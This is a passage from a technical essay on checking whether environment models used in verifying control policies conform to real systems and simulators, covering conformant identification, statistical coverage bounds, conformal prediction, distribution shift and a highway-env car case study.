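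The robot arm's results differed, although the paper says that no reachset-fitted model reproduced any of the unseen traces. The choice of generators probably explains the difference. The arm's model has a separate noise term for each joint, one shared disturbance on the state and no uncertainty about the starting state. If the noise accounts for most of the deviations, the model can combine almost any reachable output at one step with any at the next, so the two relations nearly coincide. This may not hold for another system.

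The one-step models covered all three relations, but their sets for the quadrotor were 1.67 times as wide, or about 2.8 times the area in its two output dimensions. The trace-fitted models passed the one-step check in only 5% of new pendulum cases on average, and in none for the quadrotor.

Fitting for trace conformance is also faster than fitting for reachset conformance. With 200 quadrotor test cases of 20 steps each, the reachset program took 98 seconds on average and the trace program took about 5. So there is little reason to fit only for reachset conformance when the verification query contains a policy.

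The comparison also included a simpler method that puts a box around the prediction errors and rescales it on held-out data. For quadrotor traces, its sets were 1.30 times as wide as the reference, yet they covered only 91% of the new cases. This method treats every error as an independent addition to the output, whereas ConfID's uncertainties also act on the rotor commands and the state, so they follow how real errors spread through the system.

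### Where the method breaks down

The sets ConfID finds are the smallest only for the nominal model and generators it is given. If a generator is missing, the program either accounts for its effect with the others or finds no solution.

The bound on the linearisation error was too loose for the robot arm. The arm's friction model contains the term tanh(20v), where v is the joint velocity. This term rises steeply from −1 to 1 as the joint changes direction, and its second derivative reaches about 308. With a velocity uncertainty of ±0.2 rad/s, the error bound is therefore ½ · 308 · 0.2² ≈ 6.2, although the term cannot change by more than 2. A larger error bound widens the range of possible velocities at the next step, which in turn increases the next bound. For the one-step models, the bounds diverged over several steps, so Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff could report trace coverage only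 for the linearised model. The bounds also diverged for the reachset and trace models in one of the 50 draws, which they left out of the averages.

The arm's reachset and trace models also leave out torque uncertainty, because including it would have made the bounds diverge. Torque errors are an obvious source of deviations in a motor-driven arm, but in these models those deviations have to be represented as sensor noise or as part of the shared disturbance. Such a model can reproduce every reading and still be wrong about the arm's actual position.

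### An automotive brake on a test bench

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues applied conformant identification to their car brake, using reachset conformance as the conformance relation. They recorded eight braking tests from 100 km/h, all with a commanded pressure of 54 bar, and logged the pressure and torque at 100 time steps of 15 ms. The brake's temperature and condition differed between tests. In one, they sprayed water during braking, and for another they let the surface corrode for several days.

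Without uncertainty sets, a single model fits these data poorly. A model fitted to six of the tests together had a mean squared pressure error of 0.175, compared with at most 0.023 for models fitted to individual tests. Fitting a separate model for each combination of conditions would take 96 models, even with coarse temperature ranges.

The researchers attached an uncertainty to each of six parameters and fitted the bounds to the six tests. Three bounds were zero. The others allow the rate at which pressure builds up to vary by about half its nominal value and the two sensor readings to be offset. The resulting reachable sets also contained the measurements from the two tests the researchers had held back. This was a weak check because both tests used a dry brake and the same pressure command as the rest. The researchers say that eight tests are too few for practically useful coverage guarantees.

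In the paper's abstract, the researchers promise a single model for all hardware variants, but they used the same disk and pads in every test. To cover other hardware, they propose replacing fixed values, such as the piston area and the delay of the hydraulic unit, with ranges. This is a sensible approach, but the recordings don't show whether the resulting model would contain the behaviour of a different brake.

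In a late design change, the researchers doubled the gain of the pressure controller, then recorded one new test. Between 0.2 and 0.4 s, the new pressure curve was partly outside the old model's reachable sets. They replaced the uncertainty set W with a set W' that contains the new trace and satisfies W' ⊇ λW. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the old data still apply. At λ = 1 the new set has to contain the old one, and at λ = 0 the old data no longer count. With λ = 0.99, the bound on the pressure build-up rose from 1.30 to 1.71 and the bound on the torque offset rose from 0.27 to 0.73. The updated model contains the new trace by construction, so this single test is little evidence of how well the model covers the modified brake. If no new measurements exist yet, the researchers suggest widening the set by engineering judgement, which gives no statistical guarantee.

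A neural network with 16 hidden neurons modeled a hydraulic unit whose inner workings are unknown, predicting the next pressure from the last ten measured and commanded pressures. Of the 18 uncertainties added to the network, only two had fitted bounds above zero. The reachable sets contained all eight tests but were wider than those of the physical model. All eight tests were also used to train the network and fit the bounds, so none remained for an independent check.

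Finally, they connected the network to a separately fitted friction model to predict torque from the commanded pressure. The combined model needed no further fitting, but its sets were wider than those of the physical model fitted as a whole, because parts fitted separately can't compensate for each other's errors.

A proof about a learned brake controller could not rely on these models if it used an unrolled query, because reachset conformance is not preserved under feedback in that setting. The same recordings could be used for a trace fit, and ConfID's results suggest that the sets might grow only slightly.

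### What a wider model costs the proof

Any change to the environment model invalidates the old proof, so the engineer has to run the query again. Suppose the engineer widens the disturbance in the model of the robot on the track to |w| ≤ 0.2, enough to cover the real robot, which moves 10% too far. The old policy drives whenever x ≤ 7.85, and the solver now finds a run that ends at 7.85 + 2 + 0.2 = 10.05 m, beyond the wall. This counterexample is genuine, because the real robot, started at 1.25 m, goes to 3.45, 5.65, 7.85 and then 10.05 m.

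The policy therefore has to change. A neural network would need retraining or repair, but here lowering the threshold from 7.85 to 7.7 m is enough. The highest position after four steps is then 7.7 + 2.2 = 9.9 m, and the four-step proof succeeds.

With five steps it fails again. In the additive model, a robot that has stopped at 9.9 m can drift by another 0.2 m and reach 10.1 m. The real robot's error is a tenth of the commanded distance, so when the command is 0 it stays where it is. The counterexample is a false alarm, caused by the way the model describes the error. The structured model

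> x' = x + gu, with g between 1 and 1.1,

contains the same robot without the drift.

| Environment model | Policy drives up to | Contains the real robot? | Highest position in four steps | Highest position in five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| \|w\| ≤ 0.1 | 7.85 m | No | 9.95 m | 10.05 m |
| \|w\| ≤ 0.2 | 7.85 m | Yes | 10.05 m | 10.25 m |
| \|w\| ≤ 0.2 | 7.7 m | Yes | 9.9 m | 10.1 m |
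| Gain from 1 to 1.1 | 7.7 m | Yes | 9.9 m | 9.9 m |

Under the gain model, the new policy is safe for any number of steps. A move that starts at 7.7 m or less ends at 9.9 m at most, and the robot stays put anywhere beyond 7.7 m. Proving safety for even five steps with the additive model would require a threshold below 7.6 m, and longer queries would require a lower one. The robot would then stop farther from the wall than it needs to, only because the additive model drifts.

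The gain model is also easier to refute. In it, a stopped robot does not move at all, and the technician's log contains only one transition with u = 0 to test this. If a later log shows the robot moving 1 cm during a stop, the gain model fails, whereas the additive model allows that movement. Adding a disturbance of |w| ≤ 0.01 to the gain model fixes this. The highest position after four steps is then 9.91 m, but a stopped robot can drift 1 cm per step, so the proof holds for 12 steps and fails at the 13th.

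It usually helps to model the largest errors according to their cause and cover the rest with a small additive term. However, the structure chosen for the largest errors has to be tested separately, in this case with recordings of the robot standing still.

### From fitted sets to solver constraints

For the additive model, the solver constraint is simply −0.2 ≤ x' − x − u ≤ 0.2. The gain model seems harder, because gu is a product of two unknowns and many solvers accept only linear constraints. But if the gain can take a new value at every step, it need not appear in the query at all. For u ≥ 0, the allowed successors are those with

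> u ≤ x' − x ≤ 1.1u.

If the policy can also reverse, the query needs a second case for u < 0, in which the two bounds change places.

A gain that is unknown but constant during a run has to stay in the query, because all the steps share it. The robot's policy only commands 0 or 2, so the solver can treat x' = x and x' = x + 2g as separate linear cases. For a policy with continuous actions, one can divide the range of gains into short intervals and run one query per interval, letting the gain vary within it. This allows slightly more behaviour than a constant gain, and the policy is safe if every query returns "safe".

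For a general zonotope, each step of the query gets its own variables βᵢ with −αᵢ ≤ βᵢ ≤ αᵢ, where the αᵢ are now fixed numbers, and the constraints add the sum of all βᵢgᵢ to the nominal successor. Describing the zonotope by its faces instead can make the query much larger. Lützow and Althoff give the maximum number of faces, which is 1,584 for 12 generators in six dimensions, whereas the first encoding needs 12 bounded variables per step.

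Nonlinear nominal models need another step. ConfID linearises them around the planned inputs of each test case. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff note that the linearised model could replace the nonlinear one in verification, but in a query about a policy the inputs are unknown until the solver assigns them. One alternative is to replace the nonlinear term with a linear one over the whole test region and add the largest error to the uncertainty set. For the pendulum, sin θ differs from θ by less than 0.0045 for angles within 0.3 rad. With steps of 0.05 s, this adds a disturbance of at most 0.0022 rad/s to the velocity at each step. The query should treat any run that leaves this range as a violation instead of excluding it.

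A reachability tool can work with the nonlinear model directly, but it normally adds its own bound on the linearisation error. ConfID's extra disturbance already allows for that error, so the reachable sets are larger than necessary, though the proof remains valid.

Rounding the bounds can exclude a recorded trace, because the smallest sets leave at least one measurement exactly on their boundary. Rounding a bound of 0.2004 down to 0.20, for example, may be enough. It is safer to round every bound up and then recheck all the traces against the final solver constraints.

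## What finite data show about untested behaviour

A model that contains every recorded trace may still exclude the next one. Premise 2 covers all transitions in the test region, and finitely many recordings cannot prove it without further assumptions. But if the tester draws the test cases at random, the recordings can be used to bound how often the model will fail on further test cases drawn in the same way.

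### No violations in n independent traces

Suppose an engineer fixes the environment model and then records n traces. The test cases are independent draws from one distribution, and v is the unknown probability that a trace violates the model, so the coverage is 1 − v. All n traces pass with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. If v is greater than 1 − δ^(1/n), this probability is below δ. After n passes, the engineer can therefore state with confidence 1 − δ that

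> v ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, the bound for n traces is about 3/n. It is therefore about 0.1% for 3,000 traces, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million traces.

If v were above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty such test series would have no violations. The probability that v is below 0.1% also depends on how plausible the model was before the tests, so a series with no violations does not by itself make that probability 95%.

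The robot that slips between 7.8 and 7.85 m otherwise moves exactly as commanded. If the policy drives it from random starts between 0 and 2 m, one run in 40 reaches the strip, and a series of 100 runs has about an 8% chance of missing it. After 100 passes, the 95% upper bound on the violation probability is 2.95%, which is correctly above the true value of 2.5%. Ruling out a violation probability of 2.5% at the same confidence takes 119 passes.

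The engineer must choose the model without looking at the traces used to test it. If the engineer tests ten candidate models and keeps one that passes, there are up to ten chances for a bad model to pass by luck. Replacing δ with δ/10 corrects for this and raises the bound for 3,000 traces from 0.10% to 0.18%.

### Which observations are independent

The n in the formula is the number of independent observations. Three thousand runs of 20 steps contain 60,000 transitions, but n is smaller because the transitions in a run share the same floor, battery and load. Suppose the wheels slip whenever the floor is wet, which happens on one day in a hundred, and a technician records 6,000 transitions a day for ten days. There is a 90% chance that all ten days are dry and all 60,000 transitions pass. The days are the independent observations here, so n = 10 and the bound is 26%. Similarly, for a claim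 about a fleet, 3,000 runs of a single robot count as one observation.

An engineer can get a valid bound for single transitions by checking one randomly chosen step from each independent run, but the resulting bound for a whole run grows with the horizon. If a random step violates the model with probability at most q, a run of K steps does so with probability at most Kq, since the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. With q = 0.1%, the bound is 2% for 20 steps and a useless 100% for 1,000 steps. Checking whole traces avoids this growth, because 3,000 clean runs of 20 steps give a bound of 0.1% for the entire run.

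Errors add up in the same way when the model assigns probabilities to successors instead of only listing them. For simulated dialogue partners, *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) splits the gap between the real and simulated distributions at each step into the simulator's error at that step and the gap carried over from earlier steps. The simulator's error at each step is an average over real histories under the policy, so estimating it takes real data from that policy.

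### Models fitted to the same traces

A fitted model contains the traces it was fitted to by construction, so the absence of violations in those traces is not in itself evidence about untested behaviour. The strength of the evidence depends on how many parameters the engineer fitted.

Suppose the robot's model is x' = x + u + w with |w| ≤ b, and the engineer sets b to the largest residual in n independent runs. The model excludes a new run only if that run's largest residual exceeds all those recorded. Each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to have the largest residual, so the probability of exclusion, averaged over data sets, is 1/(n + 1). For a particular data set, the probability v that the model excludes a new run exceeds p only if none of the n recorded runs came from the worst fraction p of all runs, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula applies to a model fixed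 before the data were collected, so fitting this single number does not lower the confidence.

Scenario theory extends the argument to d fitted numbers. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff apply it to ConfID's linear program and obtain

> average coverage ≥ 1 − d/(n + 1),
> confidence that v ≤ p: at least 1 − Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i traces out of n. The program also has hidden disturbances for every trace, but they prove that only the scaling factors count towards d. With 3,000 traces and 95% confidence, the bound on v is 0.16% for two factors, 0.30% for five and 1.1% for 24. The technician's log from the trace check is a single run, so it gives no guarantee at all for a model with a fitted gain error and a fitted additive disturbance. Both bounds require n > d.

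The bounds rest on these assumptions:

- The test cases, each with its trace, are independent draws from the distribution in which the model will later be used.
- The evaluation runs, which define the size that the program minimises, are independent of those test cases.
- The program has a unique solution, and solving it with only the traces that determine this solution gives the same result.

The theorem takes the nominal model and the generators as given, so these must also come from elsewhere. For the KUKA arm, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff identified the friction from two reserved trajectories. They drew the test cases for both fitting and evaluation as random windows from the same 34 other trajectories. The 98% coverage therefore applies to further windows from those recordings, and coverage could be lower for a new movement.

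The worked example is the pendulum with d = 5 and n = 500. Average coverage is at least 1 − 5/501, or 99.0%. For p = 0.05 the sum is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, so coverage is at least 95% with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶. Raising the guaranteed coverage to 98% at that confidence takes about 1,160 traces. At 95% confidence, the original 500 traces are enough to guarantee 98.2% coverage.

They also checked the bounds in simulation. For each combination of three conformance relations and four data-set sizes from 50 to 200 traces, they fitted 200 models and tested each on 1,000 new test cases. Of these 2,400 models, 5 fell below the coverage guaranteed at 99% confidence, and up to 24 would have been acceptable. The bounds were cautious because fewer traces than d usually determined the solution. For reachset and trace conformance, the average was 2.2 to 2.7 traces instead of 5. The new test cases came from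 the same simulated distribution as the old ones, so the experiment supports the mathematics but does not show whether recordings of a real machine meet the assumptions.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction reaches a similar guarantee for almost any model:

1. Fit the model with one part of the data.
2. For each of the n remaining runs, the calibration set, compute a score that measures how badly the run fits. For an environment model, this can be the largest signed distance g in the run, which is positive if some observed successor lies outside the allowed set.
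3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. If the threshold is positive, enlarge the allowed sets by that amount.

The method requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

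This probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new runs, but an engineer has only one calibration set. For independent runs without tied scores, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the exact distribution of coverage across calibration sets, Beta(k, n + 1 − k). The table applies this result to 99 calibration runs.

| Threshold | Coverage on average | Chance that this calibration set gives less than 95% |
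| --- | --- | --- |
| 95th smallest score | 95% | 44.5% |
| 98th smallest score | 98% | 3.9% |
| Largest score | 99% | 0.6% |

The usual 95% threshold therefore gives less than 95% coverage almost half the time. To claim 95% coverage with 95% confidence, the engineer should use the 98th score. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) gives a simpler bound on v, α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), but it is loose for small calibration sets. For the 95th score, it gives 17.3% at 95% confidence, compared with 9.0% from the beta distribution.

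Guarantees for a given calibration set require independent runs, not merely exchangeable ones, and separate data for fitting and calibration. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that, for some scores, the method's coverage can be zero with probability close to α.

*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) shows that choosing the threshold is itself a scenario program with d = 1. The two methods still use data differently, as ConfID's quadrotor experiment shows. With 200 traces and 16 factors, ConfID guarantees 92% coverage on average, as does a variant that fits the factors on 188 traces and rescales them with the other 12. But the guaranteed chance of reaching at least 90% coverage is 86% for ConfID and 72% for the variant. The variant's figure is lower because the probability that none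 of its 12 calibration runs falls in the worst tenth of cases is 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28. In 50 repetitions, ConfID always reached 90%, while the variant fell short up to 12 times.

Coverage also averages over test cases. A model that fails in exactly the 3% of runs that contain a 2 m command still has 97% coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the distribution. The engineer can get a guarantee for a group named in advance, such as runs with 2 m commands, by using a separate calibration set for that group.

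### Comparing two stochastic systems

Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply conformal prediction to noisy systems. They run two systems under the same random input and measure the distance between the output traces, for example the largest difference at any time. The systems conform if this distance is at most ε with probability at least 1 − α. Each calibration pair's score is its distance, and the conformal threshold computed from these scores is the estimate of ε.

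An earlier definition, in *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang and colleagues, 2020), concerns the specifications that both systems satisfy. Qin and colleagues object that two systems can satisfy a specification with nearly equal probability and still behave quite differently.

Under their own definition, if the first system satisfies a specification by a margin of at least c with probability 1 − β, the second satisfies it by at least c − ε with probability at least 1 − α − β. The only exceptions are runs in which the first system's margin is below c, which have probability β, and runs in which the two systems' traces are more than ε apart, which have probability at most α.

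The loss of margin can make the result useless. In one case study, two controllers steered a simple simulated vehicle through a series of target sets. With 3,000 calibration pairs, the first controller had a margin of 0.30 and the distance bound was 0.71, so the guaranteed margin for the second was −0.41. But the second controller met the specification with a margin of 0.11 in about 95% of runs. The same problem affects two learned lane-keeping controllers in the driving simulator CARLA, which had to stay within 2.25 of the lane centre. One run in twenty started more than 0.95 from the centre, so the first controller's margin could be at most 1.30. The distance bound was 1.88, so the guaranteed margin for the second is also negative.

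An environment model that allows sets of successors avoids part of this loss, because the signed distance g doesn't penalise variation that the model allows. Without this allowance, comparing a noisy system with a second copy of itself gives a positive distance, because the noise differs between the two runs. The case studies compared controllers only in simulation, so they provide no evidence about gaps between a simulator and hardware.

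A successor, *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025), applies conformal prediction to the difference between the true dynamics and a learned model over a finite horizon, and derives stability and safety guarantees from the result.

### Fixed inputs and policies that react

Qin and colleagues also define a stricter relation for inputs that are not known in advance. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − α, the distance is at most ε for every input at once. Their algorithm estimates a threshold for each input on a grid, takes the largest and uses continuity to cover the inputs in between.

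The stated guarantee for this algorithm does not follow from its proof. Each grid input may fail with probability α, and the failures may occur in different runs. In the worst case the probabilities add up, so the guarantee for N grid inputs is only 1 − Nα. The experiment used 25 cells with a target of 90%. A failure probability of 0.4% per cell would meet that target, and the 650 runs recorded for each cell are enough for this.

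Trace conformance must hold without exception to carry over to a policy that reacts to outputs. Suppose a system outputs a random integer b from 1 to 100, then receives a command u from the same range, and violates the model exactly when u = b. Any command fixed in advance causes a violation in 1% of runs, but the policy u = b causes one in every run.

For a short query with few actions, the sum of probabilities still gives a useful bound. The robot's policy commands either 0 or 2 m at each of four steps, so there are 16 command sequences. If 3,000 runs with randomly drawn sequences show no violation, v is at most 0.1% for a random sequence and at most 1.6% for any policy that uses these two commands. Testing the policy in the loop gives the 0.1% bound directly, but only for that policy.

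### When operation differs from the tests

In a million independent runs, technicians have manually driven the robot that moves 10% too far, never commanding more than 1 m. As in the earlier trace check, moves this short never violate the original model. At 95% confidence, v is below 0.0003%, and this bound is valid for further runs of the same kind. But the policy begins every run with a 2 m command, and every such transition violates the model, so the model's coverage in operation is zero.

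A bound can carry over if the shift between tests and operation is limited. One measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is at most τ, then

> v in operation ≤ v in the tests + τ.

With v = 0.1% and τ = 5%, the bound is 5.1%. If instead no set of test cases is more than c times as likely in operation as in the tests, the bound is cv, which is 1% for c = 10. In the example of the million logs, τ is 1 and no finite c exists, so neither bound gives any assurance.

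Conformal prediction can allow for a shift by using a higher threshold. To get 95% coverage under a shift of τ = 3%, one calibrates for 98%. With 99 runs, the threshold is then the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, extend this to f-divergences, a family of measures that includes total variation. They assume a known upper bound on the shift between design and deployment. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) makes a similar assumption about the shift between simulated and real trajectories.

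A tester who caused the shift partly knows its size. Suppose one test run in ten is an ordinary run of the policy and the rest serve other purposes. Then c is 10, and 3,000 clean runs give a bound of 1% for operation, the same as counting only the 300 policy runs.

Nobody can calculate the effect of worn wheels or a new floor this way. Comparing whole traces doesn't help much either, because divergences are very sensitive to harmless differences. If a robot always stops 1 cm further on than its simulation, the total variation distance between the two is 1, even if the model allows both stopping points. Qin and colleagues make the same objection to divergences as measures of conformance. Comparing the distributions of the score g is better, but it requires real runs, and with enough of those the engineer can calibrate on them directly. In practice, τ is therefore mostly an allowance for future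 changes, and engineers have to set it by judgement. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) notes that cautious assumptions about the gap directly widen the certificate.

Judgements of how much real data differ from simulated data can be far off. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) calibrated an estimator of a spacecraft's position and orientation on 1,000 synthetic images. Its coverage on new synthetic images was close to the intended 90%, but on two sets of real images, one version of the estimator covered the true orientation in 9–13% and 21–27% of cases. To reach 90% on the harder set, its cone of possible orientations would have had to grow from about 0.5 to 2.8 radians and contain 78% of all orientations. A fall from 90% to at most 13% means that the total variation distance between the synthetic and real data was at least 0.77, so an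 allowance of 5% or 10% would have been far too small. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) points out that such a failure gives no warning, because the predicted regions keep a plausible size and shape.

### What remains of the solver's result

The solver proves that every run the model allows is safe for K steps. An unsafe run must therefore violate the model, so

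> probability of an unsafe run ≤ v.

If 3,000 closed-loop runs conform, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of further runs from the same distribution are unsafe. The solver's part of the argument does not add to this 0.1%, but the conclusion no longer covers all runs. A robot that makes 10,000 runs a day could hit the wall ten times a day without exceeding the bound.

Running the policy 3,000 times without a crash would give the same number, with no solver or model. Conformance testing still has practical advantages, because engineers can run the tests without the wall and find faults such as the 10% overshoot sooner than by waiting for a crash. The data also help with the next policy, at least where the tests covered its commands. But if the only evidence is a few thousand clean runs of one policy, the proof does not make the statistical bound smaller.

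When a proof relies on several uncertain premises, their failure probabilities add up, and so do the chances that each bound is wrong. For example, if two component models each fail in at most 0.1% of runs, each at 95% confidence, their combined failure rate is at most 0.2% at 90% confidence. This holds only if each component's tests included the inputs it receives from the other in the connected system.

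The wording should keep the proof and the statistics apart. "The robot is safe with 95% confidence" omits the 0.1%, and "99.9% safe" omits the distribution. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues write that their modelling approach gives coverage guarantees "even for untested conditions". This is true of new test cases from the sampled distribution, but the ConfID paper explicitly excludes changed operating conditions. For the robot with the wider model and the lower threshold, an accurate claim after a clean test series would be:

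In the model with |w| ≤ 0.2, the solver proved that under the policy with threshold 7.7 m, every run that starts at a position between 0 and 2 m stays short of the wall for four steps. This robot then completed 3,000 independent four-step runs of the policy on a dry floor, with starts drawn uniformly from that range, and every trace was consistent with the model. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of further runs drawn in the same way violate the model, so at most 0.1% hit the wall.

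The first sentence of this claim still holds on a wet floor, but the other two need new data. Retraining the policy requires a new proof and new runs.

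## Testing the model against a simulator

Recording 3,000 independent runs is slow on a robot, but in a simulator it mostly takes computing time. A simulator also lets the tester start a run in any state, including one just in front of the wall, and log the full state, which the one-step check needs. Both are difficult on hardware. If the simulator is deterministic, one test of a transition is enough, because repeating it gives the same result. If the source code is available, the tester can also compare the simulator's update rule directly with the constraints in the query, which can sometimes prove an inclusion that no number of runs could.

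### What a simulator adds of its own

A simulator is itself a model, and some of its behaviour comes from the way it computes. Many simulators work in fixed time steps. The simplest scheme, Euler's method, moves a car for the whole step at the speed it had when the step began, so a braking car travels too far. At a deceleration of 5 m/s² and ten steps per second, the excess is ½ · 5 · 0.1² = 0.025 m per step. Stopping from 30 m/s takes 60 steps, so the simulated car travels 91.5 m, although the equations of motion give 90 m.

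Each of these braking steps falls 2.5 cm outside an environment model that uses the exact equations. If the proof is about the simulator, the query can use Euler's formula instead. If the simulator stands in for a real car, it is better to keep the exact equations and allow an extra ±0.025 m in position, so that the model contains both the simulator's behavior and the car's.

A fixed step can also hide events, because a simulator that checks for collisions only at the end of each step may miss a brief contact in between. Default settings determine what an action does, how strong the brakes are and where runs start, while scripts control the other agents. Any of these settings or scripts may differ from the document the environment model is based on.

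### A "brake" action that accelerates the car

Most of these problems came up in a case study for ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods. The task was to keep a car with a neural-network controller from colliding with other cars on a highway. The organisers supplied a written specification, a configuration of the simulator highway-env, and trained networks. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) builds an environment model from the specification and proves that a set of control rules is safe in that model for an unlimited length of driving time.

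Their model contains two cars in a single lane. The other car may choose any acceleration within its limits at any moment, and the controlled car makes a decision at least once every T seconds. When the controlled car is behind, the proof rests on the condition

> xₑ + vₑ²/(2b) + L < xₒ + vₒ²/(2B).

Here xₑ and vₑ are the position and speed of the controlled car, xₒ and vₒ are those of the car in front, and L is the length of a car. The controlled car can always decelerate at b or more, and the car in front can decelerate at no more than B. If the condition holds and both cars brake now, they stop without touching. The controlled car is always allowed to brake, but it may hold its speed or accelerate only if it could still stop in time by braking at its next decision.

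In the supplied simulator, the "brake" action did not match its specification. It lowered a reference speed by 5, and a low-level controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that reference. If the car was travelling at 10 with a reference speed of 20, "brake" changed the reference to 15 and the car accelerated. Prebet and colleagues pointed out in a June 2025 talk that the opposite action, "faster", had the same fault and slowed the car if the raised reference speed was still below the actual speed.

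The researchers found this mismatch by examining the supplied networks by hand. A one-step test would also find it, but only if the tester varied the reference speed. When the speed and reference speed are both 10, "brake" slows the car as the model predicts. A test that resets only the model's variables (positions and speeds) leaves the reference speed at whatever value the simulator gives it, so it could miss the mismatch.

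Prebet and colleagues switched highway-env to a setting in which the three actions set the acceleration directly, and trained a new network. This setting expects two numbers, the lowest and highest acceleration. If a user enters the list −5, 0, 5 instead, the accelerations range only from −5 to 0, and the car never speeds up.

### Two networks that did well in simulation

The new network did not crash in 1,000 runs of the default simulation. The researchers then used the verifier NCubeV to search for states in which the safety condition holds but the network chooses an action that the control rules forbid. After 3.6 hours, it had listed 14,917 regions of such states. A forbidden action does not always cause a crash, because the network may still brake in time at a later decision, so the researchers started simulations from representative states in these regions. They found 538 crashes in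 default traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking, and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop.

When the front car braked hard, the car controlled by the network also crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs that started from random states in which the safety condition held. In these runs, the controlled car had only the weakest braking that the specification guarantees.

Prebet and colleagues blame the training conditions. The other cars in highway-env follow scripts based on the Intelligent Driver Model, which was developed to study traffic congestion, and rarely brake hard. The network therefore had little opportunity to learn how to respond when one did. It had also always trained with full braking power, and probably from only a small part of the permitted starting states.

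For a second network, the researchers changed the training so that the front car began an emergency stop with 15% probability at each decision, and 80% of runs started in states that satisfied the safety condition. They also made the network smaller to speed up verification and fixed the braking strength at 5 m/s² to simplify the task. This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car, but the verifier still found thousands of states from which the network crashed.

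| | First retrained network | Second retrained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 2 layers of 256 neurons | 2 layers of 16 neurons |
| Cars in the verified property | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Crashes in 1,000 random runs behind a braking car | 996 | 0 |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from these regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from these regions, front car braking | 3,593 | 8,713 |

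The verifier chose the starting states for the last two rows, so those rows do not give crash rates. They also do not show that the second network is more dangerous, because the two verification runs covered different numbers of cars. The 8,713 crashes are compatible with the 1,000 clean runs. For starts drawn in the same way as in the clean runs, the crash probability is at most 0.3% at 95% confidence, but the verifier searched for the starts that such draws seldom produce.

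### Differences that break the proof and differences that do not

Prebet and colleagues use the term "model-to-simulation gap" for all the differences they found. For conformance, the direction of each difference matters.

| Aspect | Specification and model | Simulator | Does the model exclude the simulator's behaviour? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Brake" | Slows a moving car | Can speed it up | Yes |
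| Speed | Between 0 and a maximum V | Occasionally outside this range | Yes |
| Motion | Continuous | Euler steps | Yes |
| Car in front | May brake hard at any time | Rarely brakes | No |
| Braking power of the controlled car | Anywhere between two limits | Always the maximum | No |
| Starting states | All that satisfy the safety condition | Apparently a small subset | No |

Each difference marked "yes" makes premise 2 false for the simulator. Those marked "no" do not invalidate the proof, but they explain why the first network failed verification, since it was trained in a much milder environment than the one in the model.

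When a simulator stands in for a real system, its behavior can give reasons to add to the model but is a poor reason to remove anything from it. The simulator's cars seldom brake hard, for example, but real drivers do make emergency stops. If hard braking were removed from the model, the first network might pass verification, and the proof might even hold for the simulator, but it would not cover those stops.

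### Crashes that depend on the time step

The researchers replayed the second network's crashes with the controlled car making an emergency stop instead of following the network. According to the proof, this should always have prevented a collision, but the car still crashed in 181 cases in default traffic and in 40 behind a braking car. These emergency-stop crashes disappeared when the simulator used finer Euler steps, but the car still crashed in almost all of the same cases when it followed the network.

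The earlier braking calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the controlled car travels at 30 m/s, the car in front at 10 m/s, and both brake at 5 m/s². With ten steps per second, Euler's method adds 1.5 m to the controlled car's stopping distance but only 0.5 m to the front car's, so the final gap is 1 m too small. If the exact equations leave 0.5 m between the cars, the simulation produces a crash. With 100 steps per second, the error is 0.1 m and the simulated cars no longer crash.

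A tester who finds a crash that the model excludes can rerun the simulation with a smaller integration step before looking for a fault in the model. If the crash disappears, the integration caused it, but the simulator still doesn't conform to the model at its original step size, so the proof doesn't apply to it there.

### A model monitor that was too strict to use

Prebet and colleagues also tried to make the first network safe by checking its actions during the run. One safeguard replaces a forbidden action with braking. Another, called Justified Speculative Control, chooses the permitted action that the network rates highest. With either safeguard, the network had no crashes in 1,000 runs, in default traffic or behind a braking car.

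Justified Speculative Control normally uses a runtime monitor to check whether the environment model allows each observed transition, and it intervenes only while the transitions are allowed. In early experiments, the simulator deviated from the model so often that the monitor would have switched the safeguard off in most of the state space. The researchers therefore replaced the monitor with a weaker check of whether the current state satisfied the conditions the proof relies on. They also had to loosen the speed limits in this check because the simulator sometimes exceeded them.

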